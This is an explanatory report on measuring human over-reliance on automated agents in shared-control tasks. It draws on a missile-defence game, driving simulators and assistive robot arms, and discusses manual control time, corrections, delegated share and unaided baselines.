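# Measuring over-reliance on AI assistants in shared control: manual control time, corrections and performance against an unaided baseline

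## What shared control is and what counts as relying too much

In shared control, a person and an automated system both act on the same task in real time. In a simple example, a computer game, missiles fall towards four cities at the bottom of the screen. An automated partner (the agent) moves a crosshair to meet them, and the player fires. If the agent's aim looks wrong, the player can take over the crosshair at any moment, aim by hand, and then hand it back. In *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat (2021) used this game to study how much people leave to the agent.

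Drivers with lane-keeping assistance, wheelchair users whose chair steers around obstacles and programmers who supervise a software agent are in much the same position as the player. They have to judge repeatedly whether to leave the machine alone, and people rely on it both too much and too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The paper also mentions paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

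### Switched and blended control

Researchers use "shared control" in a wide and a narrow sense. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) traces the distinction to Sheridan and Verplank, who in 1978 used *sharing* for a person and computer working on the same task at the same time, and *trading* for working on it at different times. In those terms, the player and the agent trade control of the crosshair. Many later authors call both arrangements shared control, and this report uses that wide sense because it is more convenient here. "Switched control" means that only one party steers at a time and control passes between them. "Blended control" means that the machine combines both parties' inputs at every moment.

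A line of arithmetic shows the difference. Let *h* be the person's command at some instant (how far to turn, say) and *a* the agent's. The machine carries out

*u* = *w* · *h* + (1 − *w*) · *a*

where *w* is the person's share. Under switched control *w* is always either 0 or 1. Under blended control it can lie anywhere in between: Cimolino and Graham (2022), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, describe a powered wheelchair that takes the plain average of the two commands, so that *w* is one half. In cars the usual blended form is haptic shared control, in which a motor puts a guiding force on the steering wheel while the driver's hands add their own. The formula fits that case only loosely, since the shares then depend on how hard the driver pushes. It does show why the seconds a person spends in control are easy to count when control switches and awkward to count when it blends.

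One vehicle can use both blended and switched control. In a car with haptic steering guidance and adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the car ahead), steering is blended and speed control is switched.

Abbink, who co-wrote the driving paper, defines the narrow sense more strictly, as joint work on a task that either party could, under the right conditions, do alone. This excludes warning systems, because the person still has to decide and act. It also excludes the computers that stabilise some military aircraft, because no pilot could fly those aircraft without them. The "could do alone" condition is worth keeping for switched control as well. If a person cannot do the task unassisted, there is no unaided result to compare with the assisted one, and most of what follows depends on that comparison.

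In the driving paper, the co-authors argue against each other, partly about over-reliance. Abbink blames switched control for over-reliance because a driver who only supervises drops out of the loop. He argues that a driver who feels the agent's forces through the wheel notices the agent's limits. He cites a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the sensors failed just before a curve. The drivers with haptic guidance stayed in their lane, while every driver who had handed over the steering left the road.

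De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that blending has drawbacks of its own. Using another simulator study, on swerving to avoid a pedestrian, he calculates how many collisions to expect in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steers correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the rest. Fully automatic steering would have 10 collisions, strong haptic guidance 55 and weak haptic guidance 228. But the automatic steering in that study disconnected the wheel, so the drivers could not have overridden it. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the systems than for measuring reliance. Both sides agree in the end that blended control does better in surroundings of medium complexity and switched control in simple ones.

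Cimolino and Graham set out to describe such systems in one vocabulary, whatever field they come from. They surveyed 55 of them, from games, driving, creative tools, mobility aids, remote-controlled robots and surgery, and placed each on four axes:

- *AI Role* is the division of tasks between person and agent.
- *Supervision* is about who corrects whom.
- *Influence* is about whether either party's actions respond to the other's.
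- *Mediation* is the way the system turns two commands into one. Its two values, Combined and Selected, correspond closely to blended and switched.

Their collection includes a clone of the arcade game Missile Command that works much like Daronnat's game. The agent aims, the player shoots, and the player's aim replaces the agent's whenever the player takes over.

Supervision is the axis that matters most for studying over-reliance, because a missed correction can only count against someone whose job was to correct. In Cimolino and Graham's classification, the person supervises the agent in only 15 of the 55 systems, and in six of those the agent also supervises the person. In the other 40, either the agent alone does the correcting or nobody does. In all nine mobility aids, for instance, the agent watches for the user's mistakes.

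### Reliance and trust

In most of this literature, reliance is the behavior of leaving part of the task to the agent. It differs from trust, which Lee and See define as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

They separate trust from reliance using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and other factors can intervene between them. An operator may trust the automation and mean to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. They therefore conclude, in a much-cited remark, that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".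 In the missile game, the log would not show what a player thinks of the agent, because a player who thinks highly of it might still take the crosshair for the fun of aiming, and one who thinks poorly of it might leave it alone because too much is happening at once.

The word "overtrust" needs the same care. Lee and See use it for trust that exceeds what the automation can do, and "distrust" for trust that falls short. Both words describe a person's attitude, so someone can overtrust an agent for an entire session without any harm resulting, if the agent meets nothing it can't handle.

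Reliance also comes in degrees. Lee and See treat it as a choice to engage the automation or not, but acknowledge that this is a simplification. The degrees are easy to see in shared control, where a player can have control of the crosshair for two seconds in a minute or for fifty.

### When reliance becomes over-reliance

Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the standard vocabulary in 1997. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use of automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the performance of the people who work with it. An experiment on a single player can detect something like misuse and disuse. Abuse happens earlier, in design and management decisions, though a badly designed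 system may well lead to both misuse and disuse.

The terms complacency and automation bias often appear alongside misuse. Complacency is checking the automation too little. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), report that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Automation bias is the habit of relying on the automation to save mental effort. Both explain why a person fails to step in, but a log of control inputs does not show which one applies.

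A log can support a definition of over-reliance based on comparison. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, call users over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on "a problem that they would solve more effectively on their own". They object that many existing measures never compare how people do with and without the AI. Their definition concerns advice, but it applies to steering with little change. A person over-relies by leaving to the agent something they would have done better by stepping in, and under-relies by stepping in where the agent would have done better if left alone.

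| | Person leaves it to the agent | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Person would do better | Over-reliance | Good correction |
| Both would do equally well | Harmless | Harmless |
| Agent would do better | Good reliance | Under-reliance |

On this definition a lot of reliance and too much reliance are different things. Take an agent that never misses. A player who hands it the crosshair for the whole session relies on it as heavily as anyone can and makes no mistake in doing so. Now swap in an agent that hits three missiles in ten, and let the player behave in exactly the same way. The record of control inputs is identical, with no seconds of manual aiming and no takeovers, but for any player who can aim tolerably well it is now a record of over-reliance. (Daronnat built agents at both of these levels.)

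Relying on automation that has always worked can stop being sensible within seconds. De Winter and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues with an event that required the driver to take over. People whose automation had been 100% reliable let the danger come closer before braking than people whose automation had worked half the time, or who had driven by hand throughout. The first group may have expected the car to deal with it.

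A player can also over-rely on the agent and still score higher than they would alone. Suppose the agent alone would hit 70 missiles in 100 and the player alone would hit 50. If the player leaves everything to the agent, they beat their unaided score by 20. But if they could have hit 15 of the 30 missiles that the agent missed, and had time to take over for those 15, they over-relied on the agent 15 times.

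Any definition of this kind has two difficulties. First, someone has to decide in advance what "better" means. Hunter and colleagues give the example of work in which a quick and reasonably accurate answer may be worth more than a slow and exact one. In the missile game, a player who takes over might hit more missiles but also waste more shots, and whether that is an improvement depends on the scoring. Second, researchers can't observe what would have happened if the player had made the other choice about whether to leave a missile to the agent. They therefore need a stand-in, such as the same person's results without the agent, or a mistake they plant on purpose to see whether the person catches it.

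### Three measures for tasks without advice

Researchers can compute three measures from the logs of a shared-control task. *Manual control time* is the number of seconds the person steers. The *number of corrections* counts the times the person overrides the agent, with each correction lasting from when the person takes control until they give it back. The *relative performance score* is the person's result with the agent minus their result on the same task without it, which is the unaided baseline. Control time and corrections show how much the person handed over to the agent, but researchers need the baseline to judge whether handing it over was wise.

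Studies of advice can use simpler measures. When an AI system suggests an answer and a person accepts or rejects it, researchers can count how many wrong suggestions the person accepted, or how often people changed their own answer to match the system's. Daronnat describes an experiment of this type by Merritt and colleagues, in which participants looked at X-ray images of luggage. For each bag, an agent made one recommendation and the participant made one decision about whether the bag was suspicious.

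A moving crosshair has no such unit, because the agent aims continuously until someone stops it, rather than proposing an aim and waiting for an answer. The player accepts by doing nothing, so there is no distinct moment of acceptance for a researcher to count. Doing nothing also looks the same whether the player is watching closely and agrees or is looking away. The log does record interruptions and how long they lasted, so measurement in real-time tasks starts from them.

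Daronnat's game has one partial exception. Only the player can fire, and Daronnat treats each shot taken on the agent's aim as explicit confirmation of that aim. But a shot marks a single instant, so if the agent follows the wrong missile for three seconds and the player neither fires nor takes over, the shot count does not change.

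## Designing the task, the agent and the unaided session

The three measures require a task that people can also do alone and an agent of known skill. Daronnat's missile game is a good example of the design choices involved, partly because a new study should make some of them differently.

### The missile game

Daronnat adapted the game from *Missile Command*, a 1980 arcade game. Better-known team games such as DOTA 2 took too long to learn and left little room for a custom-made agent.

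When the player fires, a projectile flies from a gun turret to the point under the crosshair and explodes there in a small circle, destroying any missile inside it. The flight takes time, so whoever is steering has to aim ahead of the missile. The agent calculates where the projectile and missile will meet, while the player judges it by eye. Both move the crosshair at the same speed, so the agent can't do better just by moving it faster. The crosshair is yellow while the player steers, white while the agent steers and grey when neither does.

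Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, explain that they let only the player fire to make complacency less likely. A player who leaves all the aiming to the agent still has to watch the crosshair to know when to shoot, so has a good chance of noticing that the aim is off. A car that steers and brakes by itself, however, keeps going when the driver looks away for a minute. The firing rule therefore limits how much over-reliance can appear in the game, and a low figure would be weak evidence about systems that can finish the job without anyone. A researcher who wants to see people stop paying attention should let the agent fire as well, at least in some sessions.

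The rule does not prevent over-reliance altogether, since a player can keep firing at whatever the agent aims at. The first experiment even encouraged this by displaying "fire now!" when the agent was in position. Daronnat removed such messages from the later experiments because they might distract players or make the agent seem human.

### The four experiments

Daronnat ran four experiments with the game. In the table, a session is a block of rounds played under one condition.

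| Experiment | Participants | Sessions each person played | Rounds per session | Place of the unaided session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reliability and predictability | 30, in a lab | Five agents; unaided | 3 of 90 s | Always first |
| 2. Error types | 24, in a lab | Four agents; unaided | 4 of 60 s | Always first |
| 3. Hidden parts of the screen | 96, online | One agent, with a clear screen and with four kinds of obstruction; unaided | 2 of 90 s | Second, after one session with the agent |
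| 4. Visual aids | 180, online | Aiming agent; visual aid; both; unaided | 2 of 120 s | Random |

*Impact of agents' errors on performance, reliance and trust in human-agent collaboration*, by Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, describes the second experiment. Three of the experiment's four agents failed for 30 seconds at a time, at the same moments for every participant. One wavered between targets, one stopped moving and one aimed wildly. The fourth agent had no such failures.

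The third experiment kept the agent the same but, for half of each round, hid the top of the screen, the bottom, shifting bands of both, or everything except a small area around the crosshair. In the fourth experiment, each participant received one of six visual aids, such as lines showing where the missiles were heading or numbers ranking the targets.

The pandemic forced the move online. Lab participants used a game controller, while online participants used their own computer keyboards, so comparing control times within an experiment is safer than comparing them between experiments.

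### Setting the agent's reliability

Reliability is how often the agent succeeds when it works alone, so it should be measured without a human player. For the first experiment, Daronnat ran simulated games in which the agents played by themselves and counted the share of missiles they destroyed. Two agents destroyed about 70% and two about 30%. A fifth agent had no aiming error. Players on their own averaged 64%, slightly below the better pair and far above the weaker pair. This range is useful because it includes agents that people should mostly leave alone and agents that they should mostly override.

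In a simulated game, the program also has to fire the shots. A program that shoots twice at every missile will hit more missiles than a program that shoots once, even if their aim is equally good. The hit rate therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the firing rule.

Daronnat wanted the agents within each pair to be equally reliable and checked this with t-tests, which found no significant difference. This is a weak check, because a t-test on a small number of games can easily miss a real gap. Simulated games take very little time to run, so a researcher can run thousands and report each agent's hit rate with its margin of error.

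The agents' accuracy in the next two experiments is less certain. For both experiments, Daronnat's thesis gives it as 80% in one place and 70% in another. Unaided players hit 79% of missiles in the second experiment and 75% in the third, so an agent would be more accurate than the typical player at 80% but less accurate at 70%. It is therefore hard to say how much players should have relied on the agents.

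Daronnat dropped the weak agents after the first experiment, reasoning that people would hardly use them. This made the later experiments less useful for studying over-reliance, because an agent that is nearly always right gives people few chances to make mistakes by not intervening.

### How often the agent errs and how predictably

Two agents that miss equally often can be very different to work with, because a player can learn to expect a shot that is always a little too high but can't predict one that misses in a new direction each time. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) studied predictable errors in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* because many failures of real automation are systematic.

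The missile game produces both kinds by adding an error to the correct aiming point:

*aim* = *correct point* + *b* + *e*

Here *b* is an offset that is the same for every missile, and *e* is random scatter drawn from a bell curve. For the two predictable agents, the game randomly chose one of four diagonal directions for each participant's offset and kept to it, for instance above and to the right. The two unpredictable agents had only scatter.

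A short calculation gives a first guess at how much scatter to use. Treat the missile as a point, allow one shot at each, and let *s* be the standard deviation of the scatter (its typical size) in each direction. If the explosion has radius *R* and there is no offset, then

*share of missiles hit* = 1 − exp(−*R*² / 2*s*²)

The explosion in the first experiment had a radius of 45 pixels. An agent that hits 70% of the time needs a scatter of about 29 pixels, and one that hits 30% of the time needs about 53. If the shots also have a constant offset of, say, 30 pixels, the scatter has to shrink to about 19 pixels to keep the hit rate at 70%, because the shots no longer centre on the missile.

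*Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the offset changed how the agents behaved but not how well they performed. That can only be true if the offset was small or smaller scatter made up for it. Simulating each combination of offset and scatter is safer than setting one and assuming that the other makes no difference.

Anyone reading these papers should also watch the agents' names. The passages on calibration, in the thesis and in both papers, give Beta and Delta as the 70% agents and Alpha and Gamma as the 30% ones. The results table has them the other way round, and it is almost certainly right. Players hit 82% of missiles with Alpha and only 60% with Beta, which would be very odd if Alpha were the poor shot. According to the results table, the agents were:

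| | Predictable (constant offset) | Unpredictable (scatter only) |
|---|---|---|
| Hits about 70% alone | Alpha | Gamma |
| Hits about 30% alone | Beta | Delta |

Epsilon was the agent without errors. The second experiment reused the names Gamma, Delta and Epsilon for different agents.

### Instructions, difficulty and the log

Daronnat told all participants that their goal was to protect the cities by destroying the incoming missiles, that the agents would help them aim, and that they could correct the aim whenever they liked. The last instruction is essential because people who are unsure whether they may override the agent might leave it alone simply out of politeness.

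The scoring should also match the stated goal. At the end of each session, the game showed players how many missiles they had hit and missed. A researcher who then penalizes wasted shots is judging players on a goal they were never given.

It is harder to decide how much to tell participants about the agent's faults. Fan and colleagues found that people who knew about an agent's errors adjusted their trust accordingly and did better at the task, so such a briefing may remove some of the over-reliance the researcher wants to measure. In the second experiment, Daronnat told participants only that the agents behaved differently. The tutorial did include an agent designed to stop working, so that participants would learn to watch for errors and take over. This is good training, but it makes people warier than most users of a new product would be. Every participant should get the same briefing.

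Difficulty needs to vary because it changes what a person could have done alone. Daronnat controlled it mainly through the speed of the missiles and the gap between them. In the first experiment, a round had 22, 45 or 90 missiles. Ten people had tried the game unaided beforehand. Their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missiles hit with shots wasted, were 0.88 on the easy level, 0.77 on the medium and 0.46 on the hard. The easy and medium scores were too close, so Daronnat made the medium level faster.

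However, the rounds always ran from easy to hard, so players had already spent three minutes with that agent when the hard round began. If they left more to it in the hard round, the reason could be the difficulty or that they had got used to the agent. Shuffling the rounds would separate the two effects.

The log should record who is steering at every instant, with "neither" as a separate value. It should also record the positions of the crosshair and missiles, and every shot and hit. An early description of the game, by Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2019) in *Human-Agent Collaborations*, included a count of how often players corrected the agent. The later version added the seconds that players spent steering and the distance they moved the crosshair. A researcher who keeps only totals like these can't later apply a different definition of a correction. It also helps if the agent keeps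 calculating its aim while the player steers, because the log will then show what the agent would have done.

Online studies also need to check participants' equipment. Daronnat kept only participants whose computers showed more than 24 frames per second. If the game logs once per frame, the recorded start of a takeover is accurate to within about 42 milliseconds, which is precise enough for takeovers lasting a second or more.

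### Where to put the unaided session

The unaided session should have the same rounds at the same levels of difficulty as the sessions with the agent. Otherwise the relative performance score would partly reflect any difference in difficulty.

In the first two experiments, the unaided session always came first, so it showed what people could do before any agent had influenced them. But they had practised for only about two minutes, and they kept improving while they played with the agents. Some of the apparent gain from an agent may therefore come from practice. Suppose a player hits 60% alone and later 75% with an agent. If practice alone would have brought the player to 66% by then, the agent added only 9 of the 15 points.

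The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means giving different participants different orders so that each condition comes equally often in each position. With an unaided session (U) and three agents (A, B and C), four orders are enough:

- U, A, C, B
- A, B, U, C
- B, C, A, U
- C, U, B, A

Each condition also comes directly after each of the others exactly once, so no agent benefits from always following a particularly bad one. Daronnat used such a scheme in the first two experiments, but only for the agents. Comparisons between agents are therefore fairly safe from practice effects, but comparisons with the unaided session are probably biased in the agent's favour.

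The third experiment has a different problem because it didn't measure how well players did alone with most of the screen hidden. Its unaided session, listed second after one session with the agent, used a clear screen. If players left more to the agent when most of the screen was hidden, the unaided session can't show whether that was a mistake.

The fourth experiment has the best arrangement. Daronnat randomised the order of all four sessions, including the unaided one. The design also provides a second baseline, a session in which players had a visual aid but no aiming agent.

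Even so, counterbalancing corrects the average and not the individual. A player who happened to start with the unaided session still has a low baseline, and one who finished with it has a high one. This matters if the aim is to say which people over-relied. A second unaided session at the end helps, because the researcher can then estimate each person's baseline at any point in between. If the first of *n* sessions and the last are both unaided, the estimate for session *k* is

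*baseline at k* = *first* + (*k* − 1) / (*n* − 1) × (*last* − *first*)

If a player hits 60% alone in the first of seven sessions and 72% alone in the last, the estimated baseline for the fourth session is 66%. Drawing a straight line between the two unaided sessions is a simplification, since people tend to learn fastest at the beginning and may be tired by the end. Players who left most of the aiming to the agent will also have practised less, so reliance may account for part of the difference between the two unaided sessions.

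The session also has to be long enough to measure each person's performance reliably. In the first experiment it contained 157 missiles. If each missile independently has a 64% chance of a hit, one player's hit rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Half of the participants in the third experiment played an easier version with only about 37 missiles per session, which raises the standard error to about 8 points. In that version, a 5-point gain by one person could easily be due to chance, although an average over many people could still be informative.

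A second unaided session would have added four and a half minutes to the first experiment, which already took about an hour. Dropping one of the five agents would have freed enough time for it.

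## Measuring manual control time

Under switched control, manual control time (the number of seconds the person steers) is easy to read from the log but harder to interpret.

In the first experiment with the missile game, Daronnat and colleagues measured how long players controlled the crosshair in each 90-second round. Players averaged 5.34 seconds with Alpha, an agent that hit about 70% of missiles by itself and always erred in the same direction. The same players averaged 25.12 seconds with no agent. If reliance were calculated as the share of the round without manual control, it would be 94% with Alpha and 72% with no agent, so that share can't measure reliance by itself.

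Aiming takes up only part of a round. The three unaided rounds contained 157 missiles, so players steered for about half a second per missile. The crosshair stood still the rest of the time, presumably while players waited for the right moment to fire or chose the next target.

### The delegated share

A better yardstick is the time that the same person spends steering when they do the whole task by hand:

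*delegated share* = 1 − (*control time with the agent* / *control time alone*)

The result is 0% if a person steers for as long with the agent as they do alone, and 100% if they never steer. For Alpha it is 1 − 5.34 / 25.12, or 79%. The table compares the two calculations for all five agents.

| Agent | Control time per round | Share of the round without player steering | Delegated share |
|---|---|---|---|
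| Epsilon (no errors) | 1.02 s | 99% | 96% |
| Alpha (hits 70%, predictable) | 5.34 s | 94% | 79% |
| Gamma (hits 70%, unpredictable) | 10.61 s | 88% | 58% |
| Beta (hits 30%, predictable) | 24.18 s | 73% | 4% |
| Delta (hits 30%, unpredictable) | 27.68 s | 69% | −10% |
| No agent | 25.12 s | 72% | 0% |

Players hardly touched the crosshair with Epsilon, but steered nearly as much with Beta as they did alone. Epsilon and Beta differ by 92 percentage points in delegated share, but by only 26 points when manual control time is divided by the length of the round.

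Alpha and Gamma were about equally reliable, but players steered for twice as long with Gamma, whose misses they couldn't anticipate. Players may have accepted Alpha's aim more often, or they may have corrected it faster because the same small nudge worked every time. A researcher can't tell which explanation is right from total manual control time alone, and also needs the number and length of the takeovers.

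### Negative shares

Players steered for longer with Delta than with no agent. Daronnat and colleagues attribute the long control times with the weaker agents to players compensating for the agents' bad aim. A player with Delta may have to drag the crosshair back from where the agent moved it before they can start to aim, which an unaided player doesn't have to do. The −10% is weak evidence on its own, though, because the results table shows that Delta's control time differs significantly from every other agent's but not from the unaided time.

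The result was similar in *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), which compared several ways of helping people steer a simulated robot with a keyboard. Participants described one method as "too aggressive". With that method, they spent more time moving around in one place while deciding what to do next, and they gave more inputs in total.

Undoing the agent's moves also lowers delegated shares that are not negative. Suppose a player steers for 25 seconds alone. They then leave a fifth of the missiles to a poor agent, which saves 5 seconds, but spend 4 seconds dragging the crosshair back. Their control time is 24 seconds and their delegated share is 4%, the same as Beta's, even though they trusted a bad aim for one missile in five. A delegated share near zero can therefore hide reliance, most likely with bad agents, where reliance does the most harm. In the missile game, a researcher can check for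 this by also measuring the share of shots that players fired on the agent's aim.

### One share for each person

The percentages in the table come from group averages. Where individual logs are available, it is better to calculate a share for each person and then summarise those shares. Suppose two players steer for 10 and 40 seconds alone, and both steer for 8 seconds with an agent. The group averages give a delegated share of 68%, while the individual shares are 20% and 80%, with an average of 50%. The group figure gives more weight to people who steer a lot when alone, and it does not show that one of these players delegated little. Individual shares also let a researcher compare how much each person delegated with how well that person aims, which is necessary for judging over-reliance.

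Individual ratios are unstable when the unaided time is short. For someone who steers for only 4 seconds alone, each additional second of steering with the agent lowers the share by 25 percentage points. The median is therefore safer than the average, and it helps to report the difference in seconds next to it. A researcher can get a margin of error by resampling, which means drawing new groups at random from the same participants thousands of times and seeing how much the result varies.

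### What counts as steering

In the missile game, a player's panel lit up only while they were moving the crosshair. Cars need a different rule, because a driver who has switched off the automation is in control even while holding the wheel still on a straight road. If a researcher counts control from takeover to handback, an unaided driver is in control for the entire drive, so dividing by the length of the drive is correct and gives the same answer as the delegated share. Either rule works if the researcher applies it to both the assisted and the unaided session.

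Some systems let people influence the agent without taking over. Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing but Not Caring*, tested a simulated telepresence robot, a camera on wheels that someone drives from elsewhere. In its switched mode the rule was simple:

*command* = the user's input if the user gives one, otherwise the agent's

The joystick also had a speed lever, which capped the robot's speed while the agent was driving. A user could stop the robot with the lever without taking over the steering. A log that counted only takeovers would therefore record full reliance on the agent even while the user was slowing or stopping the robot.

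Using manual control time to measure reliance also assumes that the person decides when control switches. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot for which this is mostly untrue. In one version, the software takes over an arm after it classifies the operator as frustrated, stressed, tired or sad for a full second, based on video of the face, heart signals and arm movements. The operator keeps control of the other arm, so each arm would need a separate total. Manual control time would depend largely on the software's classification of the operator's emotional state, which matched the operators' own labels in only 26% of cases. The operator can stop the assistance, and those stops would be better evidence of reliance than manual control time.

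### What else changes control time

The speed of the controls strongly affects manual control time. After a pilot study, Daronnat and colleagues raised the speed of the crosshair from 600 to 800 pixels per second because players found it slow, which cuts the time needed to cover a given distance by a quarter. Input devices have similar effects. The delegated share corrects for much of this, since a slow device lengthens both the assisted and the unaided time, but it can't correct for people who avoid taking over because the device is awkward.

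Difficulty changes how much steering a round requires, so a researcher should calculate the percentage reduction in steering time separately for each level. For example, a player might steer for 10 seconds alone on an easy round and 40 on a hard one, and for 5 and 30 seconds with the agent. The reductions are 50% and 25%. Pooling the two rounds gives 30%, which mostly reflects the hard round and hides the difference between the two.

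Practice can inflate the delegated share when the unaided session comes first, as it did here. If practice had cut the steering players needed for the same work by 10% by the later sessions, the proper baseline would be 22.6 seconds instead of 25.12. This change would affect the weaker agent more, with Alpha's share falling from 79% to 76% and Beta's from 4% to −7%.

Putting the unaided session last can create the opposite problem. In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) had 66 people steer a simulated robot through a maze, once alone and once with a controller that changed their commands only to prevent a collision or another violation of the robot's limits. People who began with assistance took longer when they later steered alone, while those who began alone showed no carry-over in the assisted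 session. The researchers suggest that the first group may have come to rely on the help. An unaided time recorded after assistance may therefore be too long, which would make the delegated share too high. Reversing the order for half the participants balances the group sizes but doesn't make the two carry-over effects cancel out.

The agent also has to be available for manual control time to indicate reliance. In the second missile experiment, one agent stopped moving for 30 seconds at a time. Steering during those seconds suggests that the player noticed the failure, but it is poor evidence of how much they would leave to a working agent. Manual control time should therefore be totalled separately for periods when the agent was working and periods when it had stopped. In a driving simulator study, *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025), the automation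 was unavailable for an opening stretch, during which the researchers recorded how people responded while driving manually. Drivers could then switch the automation on and off as they liked. The opening stretch should not count towards control time with the agent, because the drivers had no choice.

Control time also leaves out the effort of watching the agent. Daronnat and colleagues suggest measuring how long people monitor the agent without correcting it. That would require something like an eye tracker, because you can't tell from a log of control inputs whether an idle player is paying attention.

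Finally, control time can't fall below zero, so it stops being informative when agents are very good. With Epsilon, players steered for about one second in ninety, and some of that may have been accidental or a test of the controls. If a better display or a longer briefing had made people rely on Epsilon even more, control time could hardly have dropped further. An agent that leaves people something to do is more useful for comparing conditions.

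### Blended control

Under blended control, the person and the machine share control at every moment, so there is no separate manual time to add up. Robotics papers usually describe the blend by the machine's share, *α*, which is 1 − *w* in the earlier formula. The person doesn't choose *α*, so a value of 0.7 doesn't mean 70% reliance. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020) fixed *α* in advance at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.99, and each of the 27 participants used all three settings to pick up objects with a robot arm.

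In other systems the software varies the weight from moment to moment. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes one that raises it from about 0.28 to 0.74 over a trial, as the user's intention becomes clearer or the surroundings become more restrictive. An average weight of 0.5 would summarise how the software behaved, but two people with that same average might have behaved quite differently. One might have pushed the joystick throughout, while the other let go as soon as the machine began to help.

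The person does choose their own input, so researchers measure that instead.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Total user input | Number of user actions, or the summed size of all joystick movements |
| No-input share | Part of the movement during which the user gives no input, divided by the whole |
| Assistance ratio | Size of the machine's input divided by the size of the user's input |
| Rejected share | User inputs that the system blocks, divided by all user inputs |

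**Total user input** is the simplest measure, but it depends strongly on the weight. Brooks and Szafir counted an average of 89 user actions per successful grasp without assistance, and 85, 65 and 44 with assistance as the weight rose. The drop from 89 to 85 was not statistically significant. People may have been equally willing to rely on the machine at every setting and needed fewer actions at higher weights because the machine did more, so comparisons of reliance need to keep the weight the same. Practice may also have reduced the number of actions in the assisted rounds, since the unassisted round always came first.

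A total also combines input that helps the machine with input that opposes it. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), ten people used a robot arm to grasp objects. Some let the robot do most of the work and only occasionally pushed it towards the right object, while others often pushed against it. The paper plots the dot product of the user's input and the machine's, which is positive when the two point in broadly the same direction and negative when they oppose each other. A researcher could report how much of each person's input has a negative dot product with the machine's. A large amount would be the equivalent, in blended control, of dragging the crosshair back from Delta.

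**The no-input share** is the measure closest to leaving something to the agent. Brooks and Szafir used it to test whether people hand over more when they can see the machine's plans. Participants wore a headset that overlays images on the real scene. The no-input share was 32.7% in the group that saw no information about the machine's plans, 38.8% in the group that saw a sphere around the object the machine was heading for, and 58.2% in the group that saw both the sphere and ghostly images of the gripper along its planned path. Only the last group differed significantly from the first. With 27 people in three groups and wide variation within each, the size of the effect is uncertain, but all groups used the same three weights, so the weights can't explain the difference.

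People gave less input when they could see the path, but the result doesn't show whether they were right to. The display might have helped them recognize when the machine needed no help, or it might have made a mediocre plan look convincing. To find out, a researcher would have to make some of the displayed plans wrong.

Letting go also slows the arm under blended control. If the user gives no input and the machine's command has a weight of 0.25, the arm moves at only a quarter of the commanded speed. Some people may keep pushing to avoid the delay, and those who let go will take longer to reach the object. The no-input share is therefore hard to compare between weights, especially if the researcher calculates it from time rather than distance.

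It also has the same flaw as dividing control time by the length of the round. People pause even when they work alone, so some of the 32.7% may have nothing to do with assistance. Comparing against an unaided session again corrects for this. If someone gives input for 8 seconds alone and 5 seconds with the machine, their input-based delegated share is 1 − 5/8, or about 38%.

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded both times this calculation needs. Twelve people used a joystick to make a robot arm do household tasks, with and without assistance. The researchers counted every time step in which a participant moved the joystick or pressed a button. With their system, people finished in about the same total time as they did alone but spent less of it giving input. The weight on the machine's input was never more than 0.1, but when the user let go, that input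 was the only thing moving the arm.

The same study shows that input time can change with the agent's abilities. In one scene, the system began with no stored skills, so participants had to steer through the whole task on the first attempt. The system then wrote new skills based on their example, and they steered less on the second and third attempts. Judging by input time alone, a researcher might conclude that people were becoming more reliant, even though the system had no skills for them to rely on during the first attempt. Participants also had to open and close the gripper themselves, so their input time could never reach zero.

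**The assistance ratio** divides the machine's input by the user's, and it is more useful as a curve over time than as a single number. In a second experiment by Javdani and colleagues, people guided a fork towards one of three bites of food. One method waited until the software was confident about which bite the person wanted. This took 29.4 seconds on average, and the method provided assistance for only 31% of the time. A low ratio early in the movement therefore resulted from the software's confidence threshold, not from reluctance to accept help. Another method immediately began moving towards all the bites. Its ratio was high at first, because many people gave little input until the fork was near the food, and then fell as they steered towards the bite they wanted. A single average would have missed this sensible division of labour. The ratio becomes infinite when the user gives no input,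 but dividing the machine's input by the sum of both inputs keeps it between 0 and 1.

**The rejected share** suits systems that can block the user's inputs. In *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (Fitzsimons, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2019), people moved a robot arm from side to side to swing a simulated pendulum upright and balance it. The software checked each movement and allowed or cancelled it. The researchers divided the number of cancelled inputs by the number of non-zero inputs, so that people couldn't score well by doing nothing.

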